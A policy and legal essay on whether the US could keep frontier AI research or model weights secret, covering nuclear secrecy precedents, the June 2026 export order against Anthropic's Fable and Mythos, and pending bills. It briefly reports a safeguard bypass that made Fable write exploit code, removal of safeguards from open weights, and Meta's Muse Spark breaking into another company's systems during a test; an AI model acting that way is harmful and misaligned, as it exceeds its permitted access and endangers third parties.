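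A born-secret law would need fewer of these exemptions at the start, because the statute itself would make the information secret. The delays would come later, when officials had to decide what to release. Developers can keep working while an agency delays a licensing rule, but under a born-secret law researchers could not share the information until the agency declassified it. The Atomic Energy Commission took 19 months to make its first broad release of nuclear research, which would be a very long delay in AI.

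### Papers, code and weights in court

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint. The government could defend it only by showing that publication would surely do "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test from the Pentagon Papers case. They add that a classification label is not a restraint until the government enforces it. This view seems too generous to a born-secret law, since an author who faced ten years in prison might abandon a paper even if the government never went to court.

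In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even one to human survival. The government would have somewhat more evidence now, such as OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, but that evidence concerns a finished model. To suppress a paper on training methods, the government would have to argue that the paper would lead to a dangerous model and the model to a catastrophe. That harm would be hard to call direct or immediate, because it would depend on months of other people's work.

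Mark and Scher think the government would do better with weights, and their main authority is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the text that programmers write and read. Arms-export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal district court agreed with him that the code was speech, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled in his favour. They read the appeals court as refusing to protect object code, the version a machine runs, because it gives instructions to a computer and communicates nothing to a person.

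They argue that weights are like object code because engineers discuss a training algorithm, teach it to graduate students and write it in Python, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one at a time. They also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans have an expressive side (the architecture) and a functional side (the lift shafts and foundations). They concede that a critic could call this comparison unfair, since a language model's function is to produce expression.

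Mark and Scher probably read too much into *Bernstein*. The Ninth Circuit seems to have left the status of object code undecided, and it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the decision is not binding. Later cases give the government better support, because courts have repeatedly allowed restrictions on software based on what it does. In 2008, for example, an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the court let the indictment stand.

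Publishing weights can also reasonably be defended as protected speech. Researchers do it partly so that colleagues can check a result and build on it, much as Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle. A judge might see a university's small experimental model as part of a scientific exchange, even if nobody can read the numbers. Still, the government would have a fair chance of defending secrecy for a frontier company's weights, but a poor chance for scientific papers. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the Atomic Energy Act, which covers ideas as well as objects.

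### Andreessen's account

Many people first heard of classifying AI research from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had met senior White House staff in Washington that May. By his account, the officials intended to let two or three large companies develop AI under close government control. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* quotes him as saying that they told him not to fund AI startups. When he objected that the government couldn't restrict mathematics that was already public, he said, the officials replied that it had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics underneath AI.

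Andreessen had a lot of money at stake. His firm had backed xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, according to TechCrunch, which added that nobody knew whom he had met or how they would remember the conversation. The Free Press' page for the interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, reports that he gave at least $4.5 million to political committees supporting Trump and discloses that he was a small early investor in Weiss's publication. He had opposed AI controls before the meetings. Fortune (2024) quotes his post from that March: "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that one could call anything mathematics, including the human brain.

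No official appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark about physics. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, came closest to answering it in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). Klein played him Andreessen's description of a plan for a few large companies and no startups, and asked whether it matched Buchanan's conversation with Andreessen. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once, that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competitiveness, and that the administration's record showed it wanted competition. He did not give a plain yes or no, and Klein did not ask him about physics.

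Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also attended meetings with the administration. He said of the supposed plan, "I don't think it's true", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. But OpenAI would presumably have been one of the favoured companies, so he had an interest too. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed Andreessen's account in March 2026 with the single word "True" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Sacks was a political opponent of the people he was accusing, and there is no sign that he attended the meetings Andreessen described.

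An official may well have said something like this, perhaps as a loose historical comparison, but the remark is poor evidence of a plan. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the same administration reported finding no evidence yet to justify restricting open-weight models. That conclusion would be strange for a government preparing to classify the mathematics of AI. The historical claim is also slightly inaccurate, since mathematics was one of the first subjects that the Atomic Energy Commission released.

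The government has since found ways to restrict AI models without classifying any research. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after an earlier directive had made Anthropic shut down its Mythos and Fable models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### One definition and five items

A definition modeled closely on the Atomic Energy Act might read: "Restricted AI Data means all data, including model weights, concerning the design, training or use of any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the Secretary of Energy has declassified it." The 10^26 threshold matches the one reported for the ATOMIC Act and is meant to exclude ordinary software and small models.

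| Item | Is it secret? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a new frontier model | Yes, once training passes the threshold | The law does what its drafter wanted, but the company's engineers now need permission to handle their own file. |
| A 70-billion-weight model that anyone could download in 2024 | No | People can still retrain it for a harmful purpose. |
| A paper on a new optimiser, tested on small models | Unclear | The author can't find out. |
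| A university course on how language models work | Yes, on a literal reading | Most of the material has been public for years. |
| An outside group's safety evaluation of the frontier model | Yes | The group can't warn the public or other developers. |

The older model falls below the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. Congress could choose a lower number, but then everyone who had downloaded the model would hold secret data, and the government would be no closer to getting the copies back.

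A fixed threshold also goes out of date, because increasingly powerful models fall below it as training becomes more efficient. With a training method as efficient as Birch's, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations would need only 2 × 10^25, and the definition would no longer cover it.

The optimiser paper is the hardest of the five. An optimiser is the procedure that sets how much each weight changes during training. Suppose a doctoral student invents a better one and tests it on models far below the threshold. Her paper does not mention any covered model, so she publishes it. A year later, a frontier company uses her optimiser in a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Her paper now arguably concerns the training of a covered model, although thousands of people have already read it. The company treats its choice of optimiser as a trade secret, so she may never learn that the legal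 status of her paper has changed.

Congress could avoid that result by covering only research done on large models, but the law would then miss much of the important research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or roughly 10^21 operations in total. The threshold in the definition is 100,000 times higher.

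The course looks easier to fix. The law could exempt public information, as Floyd Abrams wanted for nuclear data. If the exemption covered information whenever it became public, an author could escape the law by posting a paper before officials noticed it. The exemption would therefore have to be limited to information that was public by a fixed date, such as the day the law took effect. The lecturer could still teach that material, but within a few years it would be out of date, and a student who wanted to learn current methods would need a security clearance or a job at a company that used them.

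Another drafter might drop the number and cover data that would "significantly help someone build or use a model capable of causing mass casualties". This would exempt most of the course and could cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous, but people would often not know that they had created a secret. The student with the optimiser can't know whether it will help to build a dangerous model until somebody tries it at scale. A developer can learn what a finished model can do only by testing it, and even testing may not reveal it. A law can make information secret at creation only if the people who create it can recognize that their work falls under the law. A physicist who sketches a bomb knows that it is a bomb, and hard cases such as Brueckner's laser fusion are exceptions, but people developing AI usually can't tell at creation whether their work is dangerous.

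The safety evaluation stays secret under either definition if it describes a serious danger in enough detail. An exception for safety research would help with a report that only gives scores. It would be much harder to apply to a report that explains how testers got past a model's safeguards, because the developer needs that explanation and a criminal would want it.

### What nuclear secrecy started with

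The Atomic Energy Act was easier to put into effect because in 1946 the government already held nearly all the information the Act covered. When an AI law took effect, the information would already be spread among private companies, universities and foreign laboratories. Buchanan described AI as more or less the first revolutionary technology in a century that the Defense Department did not fund. This is overstated, because the department paid for a good deal of early AI research, but it is fair for today's large models. He thought the government therefore had less understanding of AI, and less influence over it, than it had with nuclear weapons and space.

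Companies have not kept all their methods secret either. Buchanan said that at the right house party in San Francisco, people don't share the model but do talk to some degree about the techniques. Legal penalties would presumably make them more careful, but the techniques they have already discussed would stay known.

Keeping a single result secret can still matter a great deal. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher quote this story from Quist's history, and it is probably their best evidence for keeping research secret. Similarly, an AI company could discover that a popular training method fails in very large models and let its rivals waste months finding out.

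But Germany had no other laboratory to correct the error, whereas several strong competitors are developing AI. Buchanan said that engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek were doing "exactly the same kind of algorithmic efficiency work" as those at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. He knew this because the White House had read DeepSeek's papers. An American secrecy law would not stop those papers. It could, however, bar an American professor from explaining a method that a Chinese company had published online, because under the definition only the Secretary can release the data.

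The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium also gave the nuclear system a second line of defence, whereas a person who steals a model's weights has a working model.

Supporters of an AI law can reply that frontier training also needs scarce hardware. Scher points out that many ideas that work well in small experiments fail in large ones, and that the benefits of some of the most important innovations vary with scale. Researchers who want to push the frontier therefore need big clusters of chips, which are easier to detect. Buchanan recalled DeepSeek's chief executive saying that the company's main obstacle was getting advanced chips, more than money or talent. Scher also argues that controls on chips and on research depend on each other, because if a government limits only chips, better algorithms will let people do more with the chips they have.

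The scarcity of advanced chips does make frontier AI easier to control than cryptography was, but chips are a weaker barrier than fissile material. Every bomb needs its own supply of that material, whereas a model needs a large cluster only during training. If the weights then leak, any number of people can run them on a few chips each. Scarce hardware therefore helps a government see who is training frontier models and limit how many can, but it does little to stop people from using a stolen copy or testing a good idea on eight chips.

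### Enforcing secrecy about research

Prosecutors have seldom used the Atomic Energy Act against leaks, even of nuclear secrets. A trial may force the government to reveal more than the defendant did, so officials often prefer to handle leaks administratively. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the FBI arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel. Some contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but the government treated the case as espionage and did not charge him under the Act. They also cite Jack Teixeira, who posted Top Secret documents in an online chat group in 2023, as a sign of how hard it has become to contain leaks. They expect AI research to be even harder to contain because a person can both do it and share it on a home computer.

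Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on AI research. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and he designed the list for an international agreement to do so. Several of the methods would also suit a domestic secrecy law:

- officials could review papers before publication
- auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978
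- AI programs could screen a company's code and report only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see its trade secrets
- the government could reward whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, a scheme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010

Secrecy rules would work best on large companies that mostly want to obey the law. Scher estimates that the number of relevant researchers is anywhere from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. The government could give that many people security clearances, since it already clears far more for defence work. But many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, who normally can't hold a clearance, so companies would have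 to move them to other work or lose them.

The methods would work worst on small groups. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of about eight H100 chips in the world, and one such cluster is enough for a lot of useful research. Investigators could look for people instead, through informants, interviews or sting operations, but those are harsh measures to use against a graduate student who has developed a new optimiser.

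He guesses that a ban backed by criminal penalties would reduce frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Under a secrecy law, companies could continue the research as long as they kept it confidential, and they would have the same commercial reasons to do it as before. The law might slow the spread of their discoveries without much reducing their number.

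Automated research would create another difficulty. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share, and perhaps all, of AI research within several years. If a company's AI agents run 500 experiments overnight and one finds a better training method, the definition makes that result secret before any employee has read it. The company would have to treat everything its agents wrote as secret until someone had checked it. Scher notes that monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, and a company could log everything they do. But someone could copy a capable agent and run it somewhere inspectors aren't monitoring.

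### The cost to science and safety research

Large companies would probably cope with a secrecy law better than universities. They already keep their most valuable methods confidential, and they have the lawyers and locked rooms the rules would require. University departments depend on publishing, and their students need papers to get jobs. Mark and Scher recognize that academic research has strong First Amendment protection, but they focus mainly on whether a classification law could survive in court and do not estimate how much it would harm science.

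Safety research would lose much of the fault-finding that outsiders do, which is hard to replace. Deeb and Roger showed that common methods of removing knowledge from a model mostly hide it, which gave every developer a reason to stop relying on those methods. They needed weights they could retrain and the freedom to publish the result. A similar test on a covered frontier model would produce Restricted AI Data, so the developer might learn of the problem while its competitors kept using the same faulty method.

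Buchanan compared AI safety to the early American railways, where block signals and air brakes prevented accidents and made people more willing to travel. Those inventions did so much good because any railway could adopt them. Under a born-secret law, an engineer who found a comparable safety method for frontier models would need official permission to tell another company about it. A sensible Secretary would quickly declassify it, but officials usually get more blame for releasing something dangerous than for withholding something useful, and safety methods often reveal how the model works.

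People who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone may accept all of these losses because they want the whole field to slow down. But even by their standards, secrecy would slow the wrong people. A company with a hundred thousand chips and staff with security clearances could continue its work in secret, while the academics and outside testers who might have noticed a danger would be the first to lose access.

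## Would a law allowing secrecy orders on individual models work?

A law modelled on the Invention Secrecy Act would not affect the student with the optimiser, because it would restrict nobody until officials had examined a finished model and objected to it. Developers rarely put weights in patent applications, so Congress would need a different trigger, most naturally a planned release. A developer would tell the government before releasing a large model, and officials would test it. If they found a serious danger, they could issue a weights order requiring the developer to keep the model's weights secret.

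No American law provides for secrecy orders on a model's weights. The Commerce Department came fairly close to issuing one in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models for 18 days.

### Notice and review

Congress would first have to decide who must give notice. A threshold of 10^26 training operations works badly as a definition of secret information, but it would do less harm as a trigger for notice, since a developer that crosses it would only have to report and wait. Congress could choose a lower number, such as 10^25, to cover more models. The law would have to exempt small changes, because hobbyists constantly retrain downloaded models and post the results.

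The law could require developers to give notice of both open and closed releases but make them wait only before publishing weights or giving copies to outsiders, since nobody can recall published weights.

Reviewers would miss things even with the kind of access that NNSA would need for its nuclear tests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards of the company's Fable 5 model before launch, by company staff, private testers and the American and British governments. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department acted on a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Reviewing an open release would at least be simpler, because reviewers could ignore the safeguards, which anyone with the weights can remove, and assess only what the model can do without them.

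### The test for an order

The patent law's test, "detrimental to the national security", is too vague for a product that thousands of people are waiting for. A narrower test might be whether the weights, alone or after modest retraining, would give someone substantially more help than public weights already do in killing large numbers of people or disabling critical infrastructure.

The comparison with public weights would decide many cases. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials applying the narrower test would have had to explain why Fable 5 was still a special danger.

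But each published model raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of small steps could put a very dangerous capability in public hands without any model failing the test. Congress could fix the baseline at the models that were public on a certain date, but officials might then block an American developer over help that a newer foreign model already gives.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. The scale covers how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily people can find the technique. The first three criteria would be useful in a test for secrecy orders on weights. The fourth would matter little, since an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards instead of bypassing them.

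### Expiry, appeal, compensation and penalties

A secrecy order on weights should probably last less than the renewable one-year term in patent law, because competitors catch up. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A six-month limit would roughly match that gap. The law could require officials to test the model again before renewing the order and compare it with whatever others had published in the meantime.

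A weights order would also need a faster and more independent appeal than a petition to the agency that requested the order. For example, the government could have seven days to ask a judge to confirm the order, and the judge could have 30 days to rule. The developer's lawyers would need clearances to see any secret test results.

Compensation would be easier to calculate than it has been for inventors. Suppose a company expects to earn $40 million in the six months after it publishes a model, from hosting it and helping customers use it. A six-month order would cost the company up to $40 million, minus whatever it earned by selling access through an API. A university that gives its weights away has no sales to lose, so it would get nothing unless Congress also compensated it for training costs.

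The patent law's maximum fine of $10,000 would not deter an AI company. A daily fine, like the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, would also work poorly, because someone can publish a file in minutes and can't take it back. It would be better to set a large single fine based on the cost of training and give courts clear power to stop an upload. The penalty for failing to give notice would have to be just as large. Otherwise, a developer that expected a secrecy order would do better to publish without asking, as *The Madison Press Connection* did.

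### Could review keep pace?

Cedar gives notice 30 days before it plans to publish its model. The model is as capable as the best closed models, which other companies launch on Cedar's planned publication date.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cedar gives notice and delivers the weights to the reviewers. |
| 30 | The reviewers report a serious danger, and the agency issues a temporary order. |
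| 37 | The government must have asked a judge to confirm the order. |
| 67 | The judge must have ruled. |
| 210 | The order expires unless the agency has renewed it. |

If the British estimate is right, other developers will publish comparable weights between about day 150 and day 240. The order would therefore keep such weights off the internet for four to seven months, if the agency renewed it when necessary. A one-year order would run until day 395, so for its last five to eight months it would restrain only Cedar.

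The delay would help more against some dangers than others. Software companies can use four months to repair flaws that the model would help attackers find, but instructions for making a weapon may be just as dangerous when the order ends as when it began.

The number of reviewers matters as much as the deadlines. Suppose 20 developers each give notice of two models a year, and each review takes one team 30 days. Three teams could finish about 36 of the 40 reviews each year, so the backlog would grow. Four teams could finish about 48, but if six developers gave notice in the same week, two of them would wait an extra month. These figures depend on the exemption for small changes. If hobbyists had to submit 4,000 retrained models a year, even one-day reviews would occupy 11 teams.

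A 30-day review would just about fit the pace at which companies release models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and published a system card for Fable 5.1 in September, so a review would take up about a third of the time between versions. NNSA's first pilot with Anthropic took about ten months, more than three times as long as that gap.

Congress would also have to decide what happens when reviewers miss a deadline. The Invention Secrecy Act restricts disclosure only if officials act. If a weights law worked the same way, Cedar could publish when a review ran late. Barring publication until the review is finished would be safer, but an understaffed office could then block a model by never finishing.

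### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Like their successors, the two shared one underlying model. Fable was public and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos was available only to vetted partners. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed an export-control licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

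The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

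On June 26 Lutnick allowed listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He kept the restrictions on Fable. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively. He kept the option to reimpose the controls. Fable became available again on July 1.

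By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. So the order produced a safer product, but every user went without Fable for 19 days. Rozenshtein adds that a control on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The legal basis

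The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect at once, without public comment.

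The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order also covered people from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant. The firm knows of no precedent for using this ground against foreign persons regardless of country.

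Using a model through the internet also probably doesn't count as exporting it. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a Fable user never receives the weights, the source code or the model's structure. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

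The department could answer that a foreign company might question a model many times and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, this argument is weak because the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some answers might be controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop or use another controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not identify any such answers.

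Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court with little reason to decide the question.

### What the June order lacked

The order resembled a good secrecy order in some respects. It named two products instead of a whole field, and officials narrowed it after two weeks and ended it when they thought the risk had fallen. It had few of the other safeguards.

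| | Patent secrecy order | June 2026 order | Weights order, as designed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A patent application | A reported bypass, three days after launch | Notice of a planned release |
| Who decides | A defence agency, whose request binds the Commissioner | The Commerce Department | A reviewing agency, then a judge |
| Test | Disclosure would be "detrimental" | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Substantial new help with a catastrophic attack |
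| Expiry | One year, renewable | No date reported | Six months, renewable after a new test |
| Appeal | To the Secretary of Commerce | No special procedure | The government must go to court |
| Compensation | Yes, though owners rarely get much | No | Yes |
| Maximum prison term | Two years | 20 years | For Congress to decide |

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department had based the order on its own evaluation of the risk. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not formally reviewed it, because "is informed" letters do not require a formal review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters instead of rules that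 apply equally to everyone.

The lack of a public standard also gave people reason to suspect the government's motives. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Officials may have had a good technical reason for treating Fable differently, but outsiders could not check it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

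The order did show that officials can act quickly. If they had needed 30 days of testing and a judge's approval first, a truly dangerous closed model would have stayed online in the meantime. A weights law should therefore allow a temporary order first and a hearing soon afterwards.

### Export controls on published weights

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Under section 734.7, the export control regulations also generally stop applying to software and technology that someone has made available to the public without restrictions.

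The department kept that exclusion when it first put weights on its control list. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler's bureau, issued a rule for "certain advanced closed-weight" models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations but excluded published weights. Many open-weight models were therefore exempt, depending on their licence terms. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it.

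Under such a rule, a company would need a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in India, but not to post them on a public website where anyone in India could download them. The department can limit this exclusion. It already keeps control of some encryption software and some files for 3D-printed guns after people post them online, and it could add weights to that list. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the problem effectively unsolvable, partly because of constitutional protection for code. That is too pessimistic about the text of the regulations, though the department would probably have to defend the change in court.

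The most useful time to intervene is just before publication. The weights are not yet public, so the department could in principle send the developer an "is informed" letter. The developer would reply that the exclusion also protects the act of publishing. Even if the department won, an export control would be poorly suited to the problem, because an American could still use the weights to attack an American hospital. A weights order would stop publication to both Americans and foreigners.

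After publication, the government could still act against the companies that host the file or rent out computers to run it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as examples, and thinks a ban would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary users. It probably would, but the main worry is someone planning an attack, who needs only one surviving copy and enough chips to run it.

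### Voluntary review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review for frontier models. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose partners for early use. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos, another developer released its new models only to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

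The review is voluntary mainly in name. When Kessler was asked in July whether the government could compel the next developer to take part, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already concluded in June that a company needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration had not published the review's framework as of mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could still share them with foreign governments.

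MacCarthy reports one detail that did become public: the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because the chipmaker Nvidia and a lobby group for small technology companies campaigned to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he considers the exemption a mistake. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. Testing that version less thoroughly makes no sense, since more people will be able to alter it.

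Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, by distillation or retraining. But the company that runs a closed model can watch for such attempts and stop them. A better answer is that reviewers should test each open model with its safeguards removed and block the few that are dangerous in that state. The present arrangement exempts open models from review, even though nobody can recall them after release, and covers only closed models, which their developers can switch off.

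### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would give the government a clear power to block dangerous frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require some form of evaluation. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Power over releases | Other main features |
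|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model. | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. | A new regulator and evaluations, as in the other two |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow. | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

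The FRONTIER Act is closest to a secrecy order, because developers could release a model unless officials objected. Without binding standards, though, a developer might not know in advance what officials would object to, as happened to Anthropic in June. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a slow review would delay every covered model, not just the dangerous ones. It would suit open-weight releases better than closed ones, because mistakes are easier to correct after a closed release.

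The SAFE AI Act deals best with the shortage of time, because evaluators who work inside a company can start testing before training ends, instead of receiving a finished model 30 days before launch. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. By then, open-weight developers would probably have had enough time to catch up with today's best closed models more than once.

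None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, with one Republican supporter. The two testing bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, as will any other bill that members have introduced.

### First Amendment safeguards

If weights are speech, a secrecy order on them is a prior restraint. Like Mark and Scher, Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Another essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expression and have a good claim to be "pure speech". If courts accepted that view, they would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight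 models.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. He proposes that Congress include First Amendment protections in any law that licenses weights, without waiting for the question to be settled. This is sensible, because if Congress left the protections out and a court later decided that weights were speech, the court could strike down the law while officials were using it to hold back a dangerous model.

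The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor, not the cinema owner, had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect the film. Any ban before the ruling had to be brief, and the court had to decide promptly. Mark and Scher recommend much the same for licensing AI models, along with clear standards. Cedar's timetable follows this pattern, but the June order did not. The Invention Secrecy Act does not either, because the inventor has to start the appeal.

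A court might require less. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that permit rules that don't depend on what a speaker says need not meet all of the *Freedman* requirements. The government would argue that the same reasoning covers a weights order, because the order depends on what a file can do. Cremean (2026) argues that courts tend to defer to the government's export-control decisions, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of those decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies. Congress should write the judge's role into a weights law, because a developer can't otherwise count on a serious hearing.

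### The case for and against individual orders

Weights orders would avoid the worst problems of a born-secret law. A developer would know which file was secret and when the restriction began. Papers, courses and most safety research would stay public. Officials would also have to test a model before keeping it secret for long, so a judge would have test results to consider. An older Just Security essay recommends judging open models one at a time for similar reasons, since blanket export controls would make developers check who was downloading their models and destroy open access.

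Foreign developers are the largest obstacle. An American order can't stop a Chinese company from publishing similar weights, and according to an essay in Lawfare, a Chinese laboratory released an open model the day after the June order. MacCarthy proposes an agreement with China on narrow technical risks, and he thinks the United States would bargain more effectively if it required a safety review before any model could be sold in the American market. That could work for companies that want American customers, but it gives no leverage over a group that posts its weights and seeks nothing in return.

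Spies could also learn from an order which model was worth stealing, much as customers learned from NSA's interest in the telephone scrambler that it was good. Keeping the order secret would rarely help. Anthropic announced the June order the same day, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. A weights law would therefore have to require strong security for any model under an order, as the strictest patent secrecy orders do for documents. A small company might not be able to afford that security, so the government would have to pay for it or store the weights itself.

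A well-guarded model could still do harm without leaving the company. Under an order that only forbids disclosure, Cedar's staff could keep using the model, and an AI agent running on Cedar's computers could break into someone else's, as Muse Spark did during its test. Congress could add limits on internal use, but it would then be regulating how companies operate AI, and the Invention Secrecy Act and its procedures weren't designed for that.

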